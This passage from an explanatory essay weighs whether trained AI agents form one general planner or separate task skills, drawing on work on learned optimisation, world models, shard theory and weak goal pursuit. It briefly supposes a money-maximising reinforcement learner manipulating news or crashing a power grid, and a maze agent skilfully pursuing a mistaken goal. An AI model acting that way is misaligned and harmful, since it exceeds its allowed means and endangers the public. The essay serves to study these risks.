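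He doesn't claim services are always safe. He warns that if someone gave a reinforcement learning system access to the internet and told it to maximise the money flowing into an account, it might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

### Why diversity might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite of the argument's conclusion. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. It calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. A table of stored answers is therefore not an optimiser, however well it performs.

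Their simple model measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search itself in each situation. It spends the rest on tuning the network's responses, but has to divide this tuning among N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training then chooses x to maximise the total for each situation:

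(P − f(x)) / N + x

The search term isn't divided by N, because the network can apply all of its search to whichever situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues leave f general. As an illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
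| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 2 situations, search hardly matters. With 200, it is best to spend everything on search.

This model starts from much the same condition as the argument from interference, that the tasks need different policies and compete for limited training. In this model, though, the competition favours a shared search procedure. If that is right, interference between task-specific skills could push training towards a planner that serves all the tasks.

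The result depends on the assumption that building a search procedure costs the same however many situations there are. Hubinger and colleagues defend this on the ground that search works in much the same way everywhere, though they admit that the cost won't be completely independent of N. But to plan in a game, a network also has to know what its actions will do there. If each game needs its own model of the rules, the cost could grow with the number of games. Suppose it is Nx² instead of x². The total becomes

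P/N − x² + x

which is highest at x = ½ for any number of games, as long as P is large enough. Adding games no longer favours search. The case for one planner is therefore better when the tasks share rules that the planner can learn once, as on DMLab-30, than when each task has its own, as on Atari.

Training also has to be able to reach the solution. Gradient descent proceeds through small improvements, and a partial search procedure may perform no better than none. Simple tasks don't need search; a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. Hubinger and colleagues add that well-tuned rules of thumb usually seem better when developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, as they often did in 2019.

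They deliberately rely on theory, because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They cite no experiments on interference or transfer between tasks. To make learned optimisers less likely, they propose keeping training tasks narrow and combining many separate services, much as Drexler suggests.

They also explain why a shared competence could be dangerous with the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red might learn to seek doors, or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that sought red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the wrong place.

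### What a general agent has to know

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seems to support unity more directly. They prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent can fully observe the environment's state. The transition probabilities are fixed, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy.

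A goal can contain several subgoals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Competence means that, for every goal up to depth n,

the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would. For any n above 1, someone who can query the policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

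√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 for a depth of 51 and 0.0105 for a depth of 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the ideal one has to encode a fairly accurate model if it can handle very long sequences, because its limit at a depth of 5,001 would be about 0.03.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can move left and then try to make the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or move right and try to make it open more than k times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. An observer can repeat the choice with different values of k to find where the agent switches. If it switches around k = 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

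Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate next state don't need such a model. An optimal policy for such an agent gives no information about the transition probabilities.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the competence assumption, because at every depth they failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

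The theorem applies to any policy that meets its conditions, whatever the network's internal structure. It would even apply to a table that stores a separate action for every history and goal. The stored actions would contain all the information needed to reconstruct the environment, but the table wouldn't use that information to plan. A federation of skills could therefore contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

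The theorem doesn't cover most multitask experiments either. It assumes a single environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and a collection of Atari games doesn't meet that condition because no action in Pong leads to Breakout. The theorem could apply within a single game, but the IMPALA network learned to maximise each game's score, not to pursue thousands of different goals.

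The proof by Richens and colleagues suggests that diversity of goals within one world matters, because training on many long goals there requires knowledge that could, in principle, support any other goal in that world. Training on one goal in each of many worlds doesn't necessarily require such knowledge. They mention Gato as an example of an agent that handles many tasks without an explicit model, but their proof doesn't rely on multitask results.

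### Shards and weak pursuit of goals

Shard theory suggests how one agent could have several goals without being a collection of separate skills. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from neuroscience and describe human values as "shards", influences on decisions that form when something rewarding happens and become active in particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time together. After many repetitions, this produces a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

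Pope and Turner imagine shards as bidding for plans. A shard that formed around juice favours plans that, according to the person's model of the world, lead to juice. Several shards can therefore use the same knowledge and planning ability while favouring different outcomes. On this view, people would belong in the table's cell for shared competence and many goals.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the idea to artificial agents trained by reinforcement as well as to humans. The theory grew out of ideas about the brain and learning from reward, not evidence of interference between tasks. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied resembles what the theory describes, since the cheese and the top-right corner separately influenced where the agent went, but that network learned only one task.

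Grace focuses more on how consistently a system pursues a goal. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees in a very limited way. A better one might also open the windows. A system at the far end of the scale might influence the local culture or build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature. Grace calls a machine a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity, and a weak pseudo-agent if it does so even less consistently than a human.

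Consistency is therefore a separate question from unity of competence and unity of goals. A system could use the same planner for everything and still pursue each goal only within ordinary limits. Grace imagines future systems that make strategic plans to increase a supermarket's profits but never try to take over people's minds, because their designers didn't train that kind of behaviour into them.

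Grace guessed that machine learning in 2022 produced something closer to a set of reflexes than to a consistent maximiser, but admitted that she didn't know. She cited no multitask experiments in support. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them.

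The Sokoban agent is evidence that trained networks can do more than react by reflex. Bush and colleagues found that as the agent developed internal plans during training, it also began to perform better when given extra computation time. A fixed set of responses wouldn't obviously benefit from that time. However, this agent also learned only one game.

### Tests on which the hypotheses disagree

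Better tests would change the goal, the rules or the network's internal plan and measure the effect. The agent should already know how to see and act in every environment, because otherwise a failure might come only from unfamiliar graphics or controls. The tests should also cover tasks that have little else in common, since even a federation could reuse one skill in two very similar games. A network may fall somewhere between the two hypotheses, for instance by using one planner for all movement and other mechanisms for conversation.

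| Observation | Unified competence predicts | Federation of skills predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives a new goal in a familiar world | It reaches the goal at or near the first attempt, even if no practised goal was similar | It succeeds only if the goal is close to one it has practised |
| One rule changes, such as a door that now stays locked, and the agent learns this while pursuing one goal | It changes its route for every goal that involves the door | It changes its route only for the goal it was pursuing, and has to relearn the others |
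| Researchers train the agent to plan further ahead in one game, without changing its perceptual layers | It also plans further ahead in other games | Its planning in the other games stays the same or gets worse |
| The agent gets extra time to think before moving | The benefit appears in many tasks at about the same stage of training, and extends to new tasks | The benefit appears separately in each task, and some tasks never show it |
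| Researchers edit the plan in one game, then make the matching edit in another | Both edits work through the same units and weights | The edits work through different units and weights, or work in only one game |
| Researchers switch off the units needed for planning in one game, and check that perception still works | Planning fails in every game | Planning fails only in that game and closely related ones |
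| Researchers keep adding games with new goals but familiar graphics, controls and rules | Each new game needs much less practice than the early ones did | Each new game needs about as much practice as before, unless it resembles an old one |
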